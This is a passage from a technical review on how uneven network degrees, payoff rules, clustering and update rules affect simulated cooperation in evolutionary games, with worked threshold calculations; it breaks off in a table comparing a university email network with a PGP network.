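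Masuda compared BA networks of 5,000 players and a mean degree of 8 with random regular networks, where every player had eight contacts. The participation cost, h, made no difference on the regular networks because it was the same for everyone. On BA networks, the turning point was h = 0.24, about a quarter of what each player earns from mutual cooperation. Below that value other players copied the hubs, but above it poorly connected players earned more and the hubs copied them. With h = 0.3, BA networks had more cooperators than regular ones only for temptation payoffs up to 1.4. With h = 0.6 that limit fell to 1.1, and at h = 1 BA networks had no advantage.

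These costs harm cooperation most before it has spread. In the two-hub example, a hub with 18 cooperating contacts out of 20 has a higher payoff than a defector with one contact until h reaches about 0.87. But when only a quarter of its contacts cooperate, the hub's payoff is negative at any h above 0.25.

At costs of about 2 or more, BA networks again seemed to have more cooperators than regular ones, but only because the simulations stopped too early. Half the population started as cooperators, and poorly connected players hardly ever changed their behavior, so about half were still cooperating after 5,000 generations.

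A cost per link subtracts the same constant from every payoff. Adding or subtracting a constant is harmless when everyone has the same number of contacts. But when degrees differ and agents compare total payoffs, adding a constant a to every payoff adds a × k to the earnings of an agent with k contacts, which changes who copies whom. Tomassini and colleagues subtracted 1 from every payoff, which is equivalent to Masuda's cost of 1, and cooperation on BA networks fell. When they added 5 instead, some runs ended with high cooperation and others with widespread defection.

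Results based on total payoffs therefore depend on where the modeler sets zero on the payoff scale. Santos and Pacheco gave two defectors a payoff of zero, so keeping a useless contact did not lower a player's total. This suits contacts that people can ignore, but is less suitable for quarrels or shared environmental problems, where people may be unable to avoid the losses.

### Which kind of payoff is more realistic?

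Total payoffs make sense if every contact adds something. A shopkeeper with 200 customers earns more than one with two, and someone choosing a business to copy will probably notice the income rather than the profit per customer. Maciejewski and colleagues also prefer totals for comparing networks, because everyone then plays the same game. But totals require a hub with 200 contacts to play 200 games in the time that an agent with two contacts plays two.

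The case for averaging payoffs is that people have limited time. Tomassini and colleagues argue that someone with many contacts is likely to interact less often with each, and that averages roughly account for the effort of maintaining relationships. Averages also give the same results when a constant is added to all the payoffs. But they overcorrect, since a person with 200 rewarding friendships gets no higher a payoff than a person with two equally rewarding ones.

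Maciejewski and colleagues modeled limited time directly. At each step, a random agent either played one game with a random contact or reconsidered its behavior. Everyone started games equally often, but hubs had more contacts who might start a game with them. For every game it starts, an agent with k contacts therefore plays about 1 + k/⟨k⟩ games in all, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree. With a mean degree of 4, a hub with 200 contacts plays 51 games and an agent with two contacts plays 1.5. The hub plays 34 times as many games, compared with 100 times as many when everyone plays with all their contacts.

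In this model, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices, which are grids where everyone has the same number of neighbors, as long as agents reconsidered often. Scale-free networks did best at about three reconsiderations per game. When agents played many games between reconsiderations, cooperation was almost the same on both kinds of network. Agents accumulated payoffs until they copied someone, so a lattice agent who happened to play more games became richer, copied others less often and became richer still. Some lattice agents therefore became as rich and stable as hubs without having more neighbors.

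Limited resources can even strengthen the effect of hubs if they limit what people give rather than what they receive. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, had each cooperator divide one fixed contribution among all its two-player games, as in public goods games with a fixed cost per individual. On scale-free networks, this rule led to much more cooperation than a fixed contribution per game. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) similarly found that cooperation did better when links were weighted inversely to degree than when all links counted equally.

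A modeler therefore has to decide whether a person with many contacts is short of time to earn from them or money to give away. If time is short, averaging payoffs over contacts is more realistic, and hubs don't help cooperation. If money is short, hubs help cooperation more than they did in the original simulations.

### Other ways of imitating

Changing the imitation rule while still using total payoffs has less consistent effects. Tomassini and colleagues had each agent always copy the most successful agent among itself and its contacts. BA networks still had more cooperation than regular, small-world or random ones, but the results were erratic. In about a fifth of 40 runs with a temptation of 1.8, cooperation collapsed early and never recovered.

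Timing was part of the cause. If all agents update at once and a defecting hub has only cooperating contacts, every contact defects in the next round. When Tomassini and colleagues updated agents one at a time in random order, cooperation was higher and fluctuated much less. Under this rule, the hub earns less as its first contacts copy it, so the others have less reason to follow.

They also tested whether established cooperation could recover from a shock. When they switched between one and five cooperating hubs to defection under the original rule, about a sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs failed to return to their earlier level of cooperation within 6,000 steps. Small random disturbances had no effect. Cooperation protected by hubs is therefore vulnerable if even a few of those hubs defect.

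Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, found a rule that reverses the usual ranking. Each agent compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in the group made up of itself and all its contacts, then adopts the strategy with the higher average for the next round. These averages use each agent's total payoff, which accumulates for several rounds before resetting to zero.

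In simulations with 1,024 agents, a mean degree of 6 and payoffs accumulated over 30 rounds, cooperation at a temptation of 1.9 was close to zero on Barabási–Albert (BA) and regular networks but fairly high on small-world networks and random graphs. This reversal of the scale-free advantage held for temptations of roughly 1.6 to 2.0, but at 1.5 BA networks still supported cooperation well. Cooperators no longer tended to occupy the hubs. BA networks tended toward either full cooperation or full defection, and defection was more likely when temptation was high.

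The long payoff memory alone doesn't explain the reversal, because BA networks remained the best when Zhang and colleagues combined the same memory with Santos and Pacheco's rule. The reversal probably happens because the new rule is deterministic. A defecting hub with a high payoff can raise the defectors' average in all its contacts' groups at once, so the contacts all switch to defection together, as they do when everyone copies the best neighbor simultaneously.

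Unequal numbers of contacts can also affect cooperation through learning, separately from payoffs. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) distinguishes the network on which people play from the one on which they learn about others. More unequal degrees in the learning network favored cooperation under two imitation rules, including in tests on contact networks from an office and among students. The measure of inequality is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩², which is 1 if everyone has the same degree, 1.25 for the exponential example network, and about 2.3 for the power-law one. An exponential tail should therefore provide some of this benefit, but less than a power law does.

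### Following the majority

People also copy what most others around them do, whatever it earns. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues added this tendency to the group game described earlier, with a fixed cost per game. An agent picks a contact at random, and its chance of copying that contact is a weighted sum of two parts. The first depends on how much more the contact earns, and the second is the share of the agent's neighborhood, including the agent, that behaves as the contact does.

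The second part, conformity, means a cooperating hub can switch to defection even if it has the highest payoff in the population. Suppose the hub has 20 contacts, half of them defectors, and gives both parts equal weight. It picks a defector half the time and then copies it with a probability of at least 0.5 × 10/21, or 24%, so its chance of switching in each round is at least about 12%. Once 18 of its 20 contacts cooperate, the chance from conformity alone falls to about 0.5%.

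Manfredi and colleagues ran 300 simulations of 1,000 agents for each setting. On a ring where everyone had four contacts, conformity helped cooperation when contributions were multiplied by 3 or more, because isolated defectors who had been earning well switched to match their neighbors. On small-world networks, conformity made almost no difference to the average level of cooperation. On BA networks, giving payoffs and conformity equal average weight clearly reduced cooperation at a multiplier of 3, and cooperation matched the level without conformity only at 5. With strong conformity, cooperation averaged near 50% for multipliers of 3 and above, because about half the populations became fully cooperative and the rest ended in full defection.

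Even without conformity, the BA network's lead over the ring tended to disappear in these simulations, which ran for up to 10 million generations. Some of the advantage reported for public goods games may therefore reflect how quickly cooperation spreads. Manfredi and colleagues also cite earlier work on two-player games in which conformity hurt cooperation on uneven networks, although averaging payoffs or making hubs less conformist could counteract this.

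### More contacts, and contacts that change

Most of these simulations use a mean degree of 4 to 8. Pacheco and colleagues tested higher values on scale-free networks of 1,000 agents. They found that when cooperators paid a fixed cost per game, cooperation hardly survived above a mean degree of 10, even though each unit of net cost to a cooperator gave the other player nine units of benefit. When cooperators instead divided one contribution among their games, cooperation survived up to a mean degree about four times as high.

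A typical social network of 1,000 people has a mean degree of about 10, so a simulation with a realistic number of contacts could lose most of the cooperation seen at a mean degree of 4. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), which started from a few cooperators, found that a higher mean degree reduced cooperation when payoffs were totalled but increased it when they were averaged, so the gap between the two payoff rules narrowed.

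In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos and colleagues let agents replace unwanted contacts. An agent linked to a defector could try to move the link to one of the defector's other contacts, and its chance of success depended on its own payoff and the defector's. The ratio W measures how often agents attempt to change links relative to how often they attempt to change their own behavior. With 30 contacts each, a benefit of twice the cost and no rewiring, 1,000 agents behaved much as they would if everyone played with everyone, and cooperation failed. Once W exceeded about 4, cooperators eliminated defectors. The required W rose with the mean degree, because there were more links to change, and fell when payoffs had less influence on decisions.

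These runs don't directly test Santos and colleagues' claim that uneven networks with many links per person need adjustable ties. Everyone started each run with the same number of links, so networks without rewiring never became uneven. Later simulations by Pacheco and colleagues provide the evidence these runs lack on fixed scale-free networks, but they also show that dividing contributions can partly replace adjustable ties.

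In the rewiring model, uneven degrees are partly a result of the game. Surviving cooperators attracted links and became hubs, and the largest degrees appeared near the critical W. The resulting tails ranged from single-scale to broad-scale, which is closer to many measured social networks than a BA network is. It is hard to say whether real people change ties fast enough, because the phone data described earlier show steady turnover in contacts but not how often people switch between cooperating and defecting. The speed at which people change ties may also evolve. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, found that competition between cooperators and defectors leads to an arms race in how quickly they adjust their ties.

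### How much the tail matters by comparison

Pacheco and colleagues also ran the same game on regular, exponential and scale-free networks, a comparison the first simulations lacked. All the networks had 1,000 agents and a mean degree of 4, and the exponential ones grew without preferential attachment. With a fixed cost per game, defectors dominated the regular networks, cooperators were able to dominate the scale-free ones, and the exponential networks had intermediate levels of cooperation. Uneven degrees therefore still helped cooperation when the tail was exponential, but less than in scale-free networks.

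In *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) found that large networks need some inequality in degree for cooperation, but that a moderate amount works best. This suggests that more extreme hubs aren't always better.

The arrangement of links can matter as much as the tail. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, used Santos and Pacheco's rule on BA networks of 1,024 agents and swapped links without changing any agent's degree. They scored each network by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of each link, summing the products and dividing by the largest sum possible with the same degrees. Cooperation was highest at scores around 0.35 to 0.45. Near 1, where hubs are linked mainly to one another, cooperation was minimal and most hubs defected. Links between hubs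 let a cooperating hub convert a defecting one, as in the two-hub example, but defection can spread along the same links.

The studies use different games and measures, so they allow only a rough ranking. The baseline for comparison is the effect of replacing a BA network with one whose degree distribution has a thinner tail. Exponential networks still had intermediate levels of cooperation, and random graphs in the earlier simulations kept clusters of permanent cooperators until the temptation to defect reached 2.

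| Change to the standard simulation | Result on scale-free networks | Compared with a thinner tail |
|---|---|---|
| Averages instead of totals | Cooperation practically gone above a temptation of 1.2 | Larger |
| Cost per link equal to the reward for mutual cooperation | No advantage over regular networks | Larger |
| Mean degree above 10, fixed ties | Cooperation hardly survives | Probably larger |
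| Comparing whole groups, with payoff memory | Falls behind random graphs at temptations of about 1.6 to 2.0 | Larger when temptation is high |
| Same degrees, hubs linked mainly to one another | Cooperation minimal | Probably larger |
| Equal weight on payoffs and conformity | Clear loss at a multiplier of 3, none at 5 | Unclear |
| Always copying the most successful neighbor | Still ahead of other networks, but erratic | Probably smaller |

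The payoff rule also determines how much the tail matters. With averaged payoffs, even replacing a BA network with a regular one changes little, so the choice between a power-law and an exponential tail can hardly matter. When cooperators divide a fixed contribution, the tail matters more than usual, because this rule produced only a moderate gain on Pacheco and colleagues' exponential networks but a very large one on their scale-free networks.

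## How does uneven degree affect cooperation when selection is weak?

In the simulations described so far, an agent's earnings strongly affected whether others copied it. Mathematicians more often study weak selection, in which earnings matter very little, because they can then calculate the outcome instead of simulating it. Under the usual assumptions, uneven degrees no longer help cooperation when selection is weak. They make cooperation harder if agents compare total earnings, and make almost no difference in a large population if agents compare average earnings.

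### The rule for regular networks

Under weak selection, game payoffs only slightly change an agent's chance of being copied. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) give each agent a reproductive rate of 1 + δf, where f is its payoff and δ (delta) is a small number. If δ is zero, the game has no effect and behavior spreads by chance alone.

The usual update rule is death–birth updating. A randomly chosen agent dies, and one of its contacts replaces it with a copy of itself, with probability proportional to that contact's reproductive rate. In social terms, a person who reconsiders their behavior always copies a contact, and is slightly more likely to copy one who earns more. The person's own earnings don't affect the choice.

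Theorists start with a single cooperator in a population of N and wait until everyone behaves alike. If selection has no effect (δ = 0), cooperation takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favors cooperation if it raises this probability above 1/N. In a population of 10,000, that threshold is only 0.01%, so selection can favor cooperation even if cooperation dies out in nearly every run.

In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found that in a large population where everyone has k contacts, selection favors cooperation in the donation game if

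b/c > k.

If each agent has four contacts, selection favors cooperation only when the benefit, b, is more than four times the cost, c. Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, gives an intuitive explanation. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Because behavior spreads locally, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other contacts than the defector does, which is worth b. But it also pays c for each of its k contacts, so it earns more only if b is larger than ck. The rule is the same if agents compare average payoffs instead of totals, because both sides are divided by k.

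### When contacts have more contacts than average

When degrees are unequal, the two ways of counting payoffs no longer give the same rule. Konno used totals and replaced k with the mean degree of a contact, because the agents competing for an empty place are all contacts of the agent who died. If the degrees of linked agents are unrelated, the condition becomes

b/c > ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩.

The critical benefit-to-cost ratio equals the mean degree plus the variance divided by the mean, so any inequality in degree raises it. With a mean degree of 4, the critical ratio is 4 for a regular network, 5 for the exponential example network and about 9 for the power-law one. If the population grows from 10,000 to a million, the power-law network's ratio rises to about 14 while the others stay the same. In an infinite power-law network with an exponent of 3 or less, no benefit would be large enough to favor cooperation.

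The power-law figures are less certain than the exponential one. Konno checked the condition on simulated scale-free networks of 600 agents, but these had an exponent of 7.5. With a mean degree of 10, the average contact in such a network has about 13.6 contacts by the mean-field method, compared with 12.5 in an exponential network and 16 in a BA network. Konno therefore tested networks with a tail closer to an exponential than to the BA model's.

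The derivation also uses the same average degree for every contact. In a real scale-free network, most of a hub's contacts have few links and copy the hub often. Suppose a hub has cooperated for a long time and has 200 contacts with four links each. About a quarter of those contacts, or 50, will have last copied the hub, far more than the one extra cooperator in Konno's argument. The condition therefore probably overstates how much very large hubs harm cooperation.

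### Why hubs helped in the first simulations

Konno suggested that the contradiction with earlier simulations came from differences in the rules of the game, and several of these differences put hubs at a disadvantage. The most important is the strength of selection. Santos and colleagues described the advantage of uneven networks as a result for strong selection. Under weak selection, high earnings do little to spread a hub's behavior. The cooperating hub in the two-hub example ended up earning 18, but with δ = 0.001 it has only a 50.4% chance of winning the empty place against an agent earning 1.

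In Konno's game, unlike Santos and Pacheco's, cooperators also lose payoff when they meet defectors. A lone cooperator with 200 contacts loses 200c and receives nothing. The starting conditions differ too, because many hubs in the first simulations had cooperating contacts from the start, whereas the weak-selection calculation starts with a single cooperator. Hubs can therefore sustain widespread cooperation under Santos and Pacheco's rules but hinder a single cooperator under Konno's.

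### The exact threshold

Allen and colleagues found an exact condition for selection to favor cooperation on any network, under weak selection and death–birth updating with average payoffs. The condition depends on how long two random walkers take to meet. The walkers start on two agents, i and j. At every step, one walker, chosen at random, moves to a random contact of the agent it is on. The meeting time τ_ij is the average number of steps until both walkers are on the same agent.

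Each agent copied its behavior from a contact, who had earlier copied another contact, and the walkers follow this chain back in time. Two agents whose walkers take longer to meet spend more time behaving differently.

Now take a random walk of n steps whose starting point is chosen with probability proportional to degree, and let t_n be the average meeting time between its two ends. The critical ratio is

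(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

A cooperator competes with agents two steps away, because either can replace the contact they share. The numerator, t₂, reflects how much more often the cooperator bears the cost of cooperating than such a competitor does. The denominator, t₃ − t₁, reflects how much more often the cooperator's contacts cooperate than the competitor's contacts do. If t₃ is no larger than t₁, no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation.

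The smallest network on which selection can favor cooperation is a line of four agents, A–B–C–D. By symmetry, it has four different meeting times:

- τ_AB = 1 + ¼τ_AC
- τ_BC = 1 + ½τ_AC
- τ_AD = 1 + τ_AC
- τ_AC = 1 + ½τ_BC + ¼τ_AB + ¼τ_AD

In the first equation, walkers on A and B meet at the next step unless the walker on B is the one that moves (probability ½) and it goes to C rather than A (also probability ½). Solving the equations gives τ_AC = 32/7, τ_AB = 15/7, τ_BC = 23/7 and τ_AD = 39/7.

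A one-step walk follows each of the three links equally often, so t₁ = (15/7 + 23/7 + 15/7)/3 = 53/21. A two-step walk returns to its start two-thirds of the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ = (1/3) × 32/7 = 32/21. The two ends of a three-step walk are joined by an outer link half the time and by the middle link 5/12 of the time. In the remaining 1/12 they are A and D. This gives t₃ = 61/21, and therefore

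(b/c)* = 32/(61 − 53) = 4.

The threshold is high for a network with a mean degree of only 1.5 because, in such a small population, helping a contact often helps a competitor too. For a regular network, the exact threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which approaches k only when N is much larger than k.

### Totals, averages and the second moment

The exact method requires N(N − 1)/2 equations, or about 50 million for 10,000 agents. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models*, derived an approximation for average payoffs by assuming that two walkers who start on the same agent take equally long to meet again, whichever agent it is. With h = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩², the measure of inequality in degree used earlier, it is

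(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2h) / (N/⟨k⟩ − 2h).

For the line of four agents, this happens to give exactly 4. As N grows, the terms with h become negligible and the threshold approaches the mean degree. The mean of k squared therefore matters mainly in small populations, but in Konno's condition it matters at every population size.

| Network, mean degree 4 | Totals, 10,000 agents | Totals, 1 million agents | Averages, 10,000 agents |
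|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Exponential tail | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Power-law tail | about 9 | about 14 | 4.01 |

Uneven degree has little effect when payoffs are averaged because the threshold stays close to the mean degree. Suppose an agent picks a random contact, and that contact then picks one of its own contacts at random. Allen and colleagues found that in many large networks, the threshold is 1 divided by the average probability that the second pick is the original agent. If each agent is weighted by its number of links, this average is 1/⟨k⟩ on any network with equally strong links, however unequal the degrees are. The exact average weights agents somewhat differently, so the mean degree only approximates the threshold.

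Allen and colleagues calculated exact thresholds for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 agents. In 71% of them, selection could favor cooperation if the benefit was large enough, and the threshold was always higher than the mean degree in those graphs. Konno's condition reasonably approximated the threshold in many graphs, but thresholds varied considerably even among graphs with the same mean degree of a contact.

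This agreement is partly due to the graphs being small. Allen and colleagues used averages, whereas Konno's condition is for totals. With 100 agents, a mean degree of 8 and h = 1.5, the approximation for averages gives a threshold of about 10, not far from Konno's 12. With 10,000 agents, the approximation gives 8.0, while Konno's value is still 12.

Neither approximation covers networks where hubs are linked mainly to poorly connected agents. On a star, where every other agent is linked only to one hub, t₃ equals t₁ and selection never favors cooperation. But Allen and colleagues showed that joining the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold to about 2.5. With 100 outer agents per star, the exact threshold is 2.52 for average payoffs, while their formula for total payoffs gives 1.07. Once one star cooperates and the other defects, the cooperating hub earns about 100(b − c) in total,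 so any net benefit gives it an advantage. With total payoffs, hubs can therefore help cooperation even under weak selection, depending on how agents are linked.

### Thresholds on measured networks

Allen and colleagues also applied their method to seven human and animal networks. When every observed association counted equally, the zebra and wild ass networks were so dense that they behaved like populations without a network. They could favor cooperation when the animals' preferred companions counted for much more than occasional ones.

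Larger networks have become easier to study. McAvoy (2026), in *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time*, reduced the number of operations needed to find all the meeting times from about N⁶ to N⁴ in practice. A laptop needed about three minutes for the largest of eight Facebook networks, which had 2,312 people.

These networks had mean degrees of 39 to 83. Even if everyone in each network had the same number of friends, the formula for regular networks would give benefit-to-cost thresholds of about 42 to 93. In dense networks like these, the number of contacts is a bigger obstacle to cooperation than the shape of the degree distribution's tail. A benefit 42 times the cost is far above the ratios in most of the simulations described earlier.

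McAvoy also compared an email network of 986 people (mean degree about 33) with 100 shuffled versions that had the same degrees. The threshold was about 5% higher in the real network than in the shuffled versions for each of three ways of sharing costs and benefits, so this network's degrees predicted its threshold fairly well. That isn't true of every network, since Allen and colleagues found six-agent networks with the same degrees but different thresholds.

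### Giving hubs weaker ties

The thresholds fall if some ties count more than others. Suppose everyone in a large population has four ties, one of them ten times as strong as each of the others. A tie's strength affects both how much a game counts and how likely a contact is to be copied. Allen and colleagues' formula then gives a threshold of 13²/103, or about 1.6, instead of the 4 it gives for equal ties, because strongly tied partners usually copy each other.

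*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* uses the same idea to weaken the ties of hubs. The weight of each link is proportional to 1/(k_i k_j), where k_i and k_j are the numbers of contacts of the two agents it joins. Suppose an agent has two contacts, one who also has two contacts and a hub with 20. The links to them have relative weights 1/4 and 1/40, so the agent has 91% of its interactions with the less connected contact.

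The study compared regular, small-world, random and scale-free networks of 100 agents with about four contacts each, using average payoffs and death–birth updating. With equal weights, the threshold rose as degrees became more unequal. With inverse weights, the order reversed, and the uneven networks favored cooperation more easily than the regular one, partly because the weights made the agents more equal. In the scale-free network, h fell from 2.07 to 1.28 when calculated from total link strength instead of the number of contacts.

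Across nearly 30,000 artificial networks of 100 agents, inverse weights raised the share of networks that could favor cooperation in the donation game from 79% to 87%. The share rose more in public goods games, from 42% to 76%. In those games, a network counted if cooperation could spread when contributions were multiplied by less than the average group size, so that in an average group a contribution returns less to the contributor than they put in.

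The weights also lowered the estimated thresholds for both games on all 13 real networks in the study. For a karate club with 34 members and 77 friendships, the threshold for the donation game fell from 7.35 to 3.68. The original value is well above the mean degree of 4.5 mainly because the club is small. With 10,000 members and equally uneven degrees, the approximation for equal weights would give about 4.5.

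The researchers assigned these weights to the real networks and did not measure how strong the ties were. The results show what would happen if hubs had weak ties. That assumption is plausible for people with limited time, but testing it requires data on actual contact.

### Who pays and who benefits

As in the earlier simulations, it also matters whether cooperators pay for each contact or divide a fixed contribution. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* compares three arrangements in which agents add up their payoffs. Its thresholds for a network of 379 scientific coauthors are:

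| Cost to a cooperator | Benefit to its contacts | Example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| c for each contact | b to each | Separate favors | 7.21 |
| c in total | b divided equally among them | A fixed donation | 2.57 |
| c in total | b to each | Maintaining a park | 0.85 |

On a regular network, these arrangements differ only in the units of b and c, but on an uneven network they can produce different outcomes. The threshold of 0.85 looks low because b is the benefit to each contact. At that threshold, a cooperator with five contacts still creates total benefits worth more than four times the cost. The figures are also for imitation updating, in which agents can keep their own behavior, so they aren't directly comparable with the death–birth thresholds above.

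Uneven degrees have the opposite effect under another update rule, pairwise comparison, in which an agent compares its earnings with those of one random contact and is slightly more likely to copy a contact who earns more. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* proves that selection under this rule never favors cooperation on networks where all agents occupy equivalent positions, but can favor it on uneven ones. In a million preferential-attachment networks of 100 agents, the benefit-to-cost threshold for a fixed donation was often below 1, so selection could favor donations that cost more than they were worth. The threshold was always above 1 when cooperators paid separately for each contact.

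In the coauthor network, a fixed donation with b/c just above 2.57 increases total wealth, but 75 of the 379 scientists end up with less than if nobody had donated. Everyone gains only if b/c is at least 34. A scientist whose only coauthor has many other coauthors pays the full cost but gets back a small share of that coauthor's donation, while the coauthor receives donations from all of their coauthors.

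## How do the clustering and communities of real networks change simulated cooperation?

The arrangement of links can change simulated cooperation as much as the tail of the degree distribution does. Whether it raises or lowers cooperation depends on the temptation to defect and on how close together the hubs are. The clearest evidence comes from networks that share a degree distribution and differ only in who is linked to whom.

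### Adding triangles to a BA network

The Holme–Kim model adds triangles to a BA network by changing one step of its growth. Each new node makes its first link by preferential attachment, say to node j. For each of its other m − 1 links, it links to a random contact of j with probability p, which closes a triangle, and otherwise uses preferential attachment again. The model is the same as BA when p is 0, and raising p adds triangles but leaves the degree exponent at 3.

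Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, used this model to build networks of 5,000 agents with a mean degree of 6 and clustering coefficients from 0 to 0.65. The degrees of linked agents were unrelated at every setting, so assortativity couldn't explain any difference in cooperation. They used the same game and imitation rule as Santos and Pacheco.

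On the most clustered networks, nearly everyone cooperated up to a temptation of 2, while cooperation declined steadily on the networks without triangles. Between 2 and 2.5, cooperation on the most clustered networks collapsed and fell below the level on networks with few triangles, where it died out more slowly.

Triangles help cooperation because they link a hub's poorly connected contacts to one another. If the hub switches to defection, these contacts still earn something from each other, so they have less reason to copy it. Suppose the temptation is 1.5 and a defecting hub has five contacts, two of whom still cooperate, so the hub earns 3. A cooperator who earns nothing and compares itself with the hub will copy it with a probability of 3/(5 × 1.5), or 40%. If the two cooperators are linked, each earns 1 and the probability falls to 27%. The protection is weaker around large hubs, since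 with 20 contacts and the same share of cooperators, one such link lowers the probability only from 40% to 37%.

The collapse of cooperation at high temptation is harder to explain. Assenza and colleagues found that in highly clustered networks, defection spread among agents of all degrees at the same time instead of reaching the hubs last, so no core of cooperating hubs remained.

Their most clustered networks have more triangles than most social networks. They averaged clustering over agents, which gives most of the weight to the many agents with few contacts. At the top setting, each newcomer creates at least two triangles, and the mean-field estimate is about 35 connected triples per agent. The clustering coefficient for the whole network is therefore roughly 0.2, while the trend for social networks of this size predicts 0.08. A typical social network is closer to the middle of their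 range.

### Clustered networks with distant hubs

The Klemm–Eguíluz networks described earlier have even more triangles, with a clustering coefficient of 5/6, yet they reduce cooperation. As the network grows, only m nodes accept links at any time. Each new node links to all m and begins accepting links itself, and then one of the group stops, most likely one with few links. This produces a long chain of densely connected neighborhoods.

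*Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2009) compared these clustered networks with BA networks that had the same exponent of 3, again under Santos and Pacheco's rule. With 10,000 agents, everyone cooperated on both kinds of network up to a temptation of about 1.4. Above that, cooperation fell much faster on the clustered networks. At a temptation of 2, cooperation on the clustered networks was half the BA level when the mean degree was 4. When the mean degree was 8, it was zero, compared with about 40% on BA networks.

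Li and colleagues attributed the difference to the distance between hubs. On average, the shortest path between two agents with at least 50 contacts passed through more than 100 other agents in the clustered network, but just over one in the BA network.

A defecting hub with no direct link to a cooperating hub can keep defecting indefinitely, while the agents between them switch between cooperating and defecting. Li and colleagues simulated two hubs with 50 links each, with the temptation to defect set at 1.5. The defecting side eventually became fully cooperative when the hubs were directly linked, but cooperation there stayed close to zero when ten agents sat between them.

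| Temptation | Triangles added, hubs close together | Triangles added, hubs far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.4 | Little effect, since cooperation is already high | No effect |
| 1.4 to 2 | More cooperation than on a BA network | Less cooperation |
| Above 2 | Sudden collapse, then less cooperation | Less cooperation |

A clustering coefficient therefore doesn't predict cooperation by itself, even when the degree distribution is fixed.

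### Triangles when degrees are equal

Triangles can also help cooperation in networks without hubs. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) cites a proof that, on square grids, a rectangular block of cooperators at least three agents on each side can resist invasion even at temptations between 5/3 and 8/3. A random network in which everyone has the same degree contains few short loops, so it can't hold such compact blocks. *The topological issues of cooperation* (2011) compared grids and random networks with eight contacts per agent and found more cooperation on the grids. But smaller groups of cooperators could expand on the random networks if they started in the right places.

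In small-world networks, long-range links seem to reduce cooperation more than the loss of triangles does. In *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2020) simulated a donation game among 1,000 agents with a mean degree of 4, a benefit six times the cost, death–birth updating and moderately strong selection. Median cooperation was 79% on a ring, 68% after random rewiring of 10% of the links and 66% after rewiring all of them. By the standard formula, 10% rewiring lowers clustering only from 0.5 to about 0.36, so most of the loss in cooperation happened while most of the triangles remained.

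The update rule matters too. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) found that higher clustering clearly promoted cooperation only under death–birth updating.

### Groups of similar agents

Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, explained clustering by placing every agent on a disc. Agents with more contacts are closer to the center, and agents at similar angles are alike in some way. Two agents are more likely to be linked if they are close together, with distance measured in hyperbolic geometry, where space expands rapidly toward the edge. Triangles are common because two agents who are both close to a third are usually close to each other.

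In one simulation, 5,000 agents played a donation game in which the benefit was six times the cost. They compared total payoffs and sometimes copied a contact who was doing worse. Cooperation fell at first, and the remaining cooperators became concentrated at certain angles in the hidden space. Cooperation then spread outward from these groups. Kleineberg calls them metric clusters because their members are close together in that space, not merely linked. A metric cluster has fewer links to defectors than a connected group of cooperators spread around the disc. In a small example, the metric cluster had 53 such links and the spread-out group had 125.

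Kleineberg then made the game harder, with a benefit only three times the cost, and varied which half of the 20,000 agents cooperated at the start. If the initial cooperators were chosen at random, cooperation always ended up very low. If they were mainly hubs, cooperation became high, but only on networks with very uneven degrees. If they occupied one half of the disc, cooperation survived with roughly an exponent above 2.5, average clustering above 0.5, and a cluster of more than 1,000 agents. A BA network meets the exponent condition, but its clustering is far too low.

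Two measured networks showed the same contrast. In a network of 1,905 co-authors of papers on molecular networks, with an exponent of 3.9 and clustering of 0.66, starting with cooperating hubs never did better than starting with a cooperating metric cluster. For some payoffs, only the metric cluster kept final cooperation above 30%. Hubs were more effective on a map of connections between Internet operators, which had an exponent of 2.1 and clustering of 0.22.

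This suggests that groups of similar people could sustain cooperation in place of hubs in social networks with steep tails. But the two networks differ in many ways besides their exponents, and co-authorship data exaggerate clustering. In the harder game, the clusters also survived only because Kleineberg started the simulation with them. He argues that such a start can be more realistic than a random one, since similar actors often behave alike.

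### Two social networks with opposite results

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, in *Mesoscopic structure conditions the emergence of cooperation on social networks*, most directly test whether the tail of a social network's degree distribution predicts cooperation. They used a network of emails at a Spanish university and a network of users of the encryption program PGP, who vouch for one another's identity by signing each other's keys. They chose these networks because each link required a personal exchange in both directions, unlike links between people who appeared in the same film or co-wrote a paper.

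Half of the agents cooperated at the start. Each agent added up its payoffs in the weak prisoner's dilemma and copied the most successful agent among itself and its contacts, with all agents updating at once. Lozano and colleagues averaged 1,000 simulations for each temptation value and repeated the simulations on shuffled networks with the same degrees.

| | University email | PGP users |
|---|---|---|
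| Agents | 1,133 | 10,680 |
| Tail | Exponential, κ = 9.2 | Power law, exponent 2.63 below 40 contacts and 4.0 above |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Assortativity | 0.08 | 0.24 |
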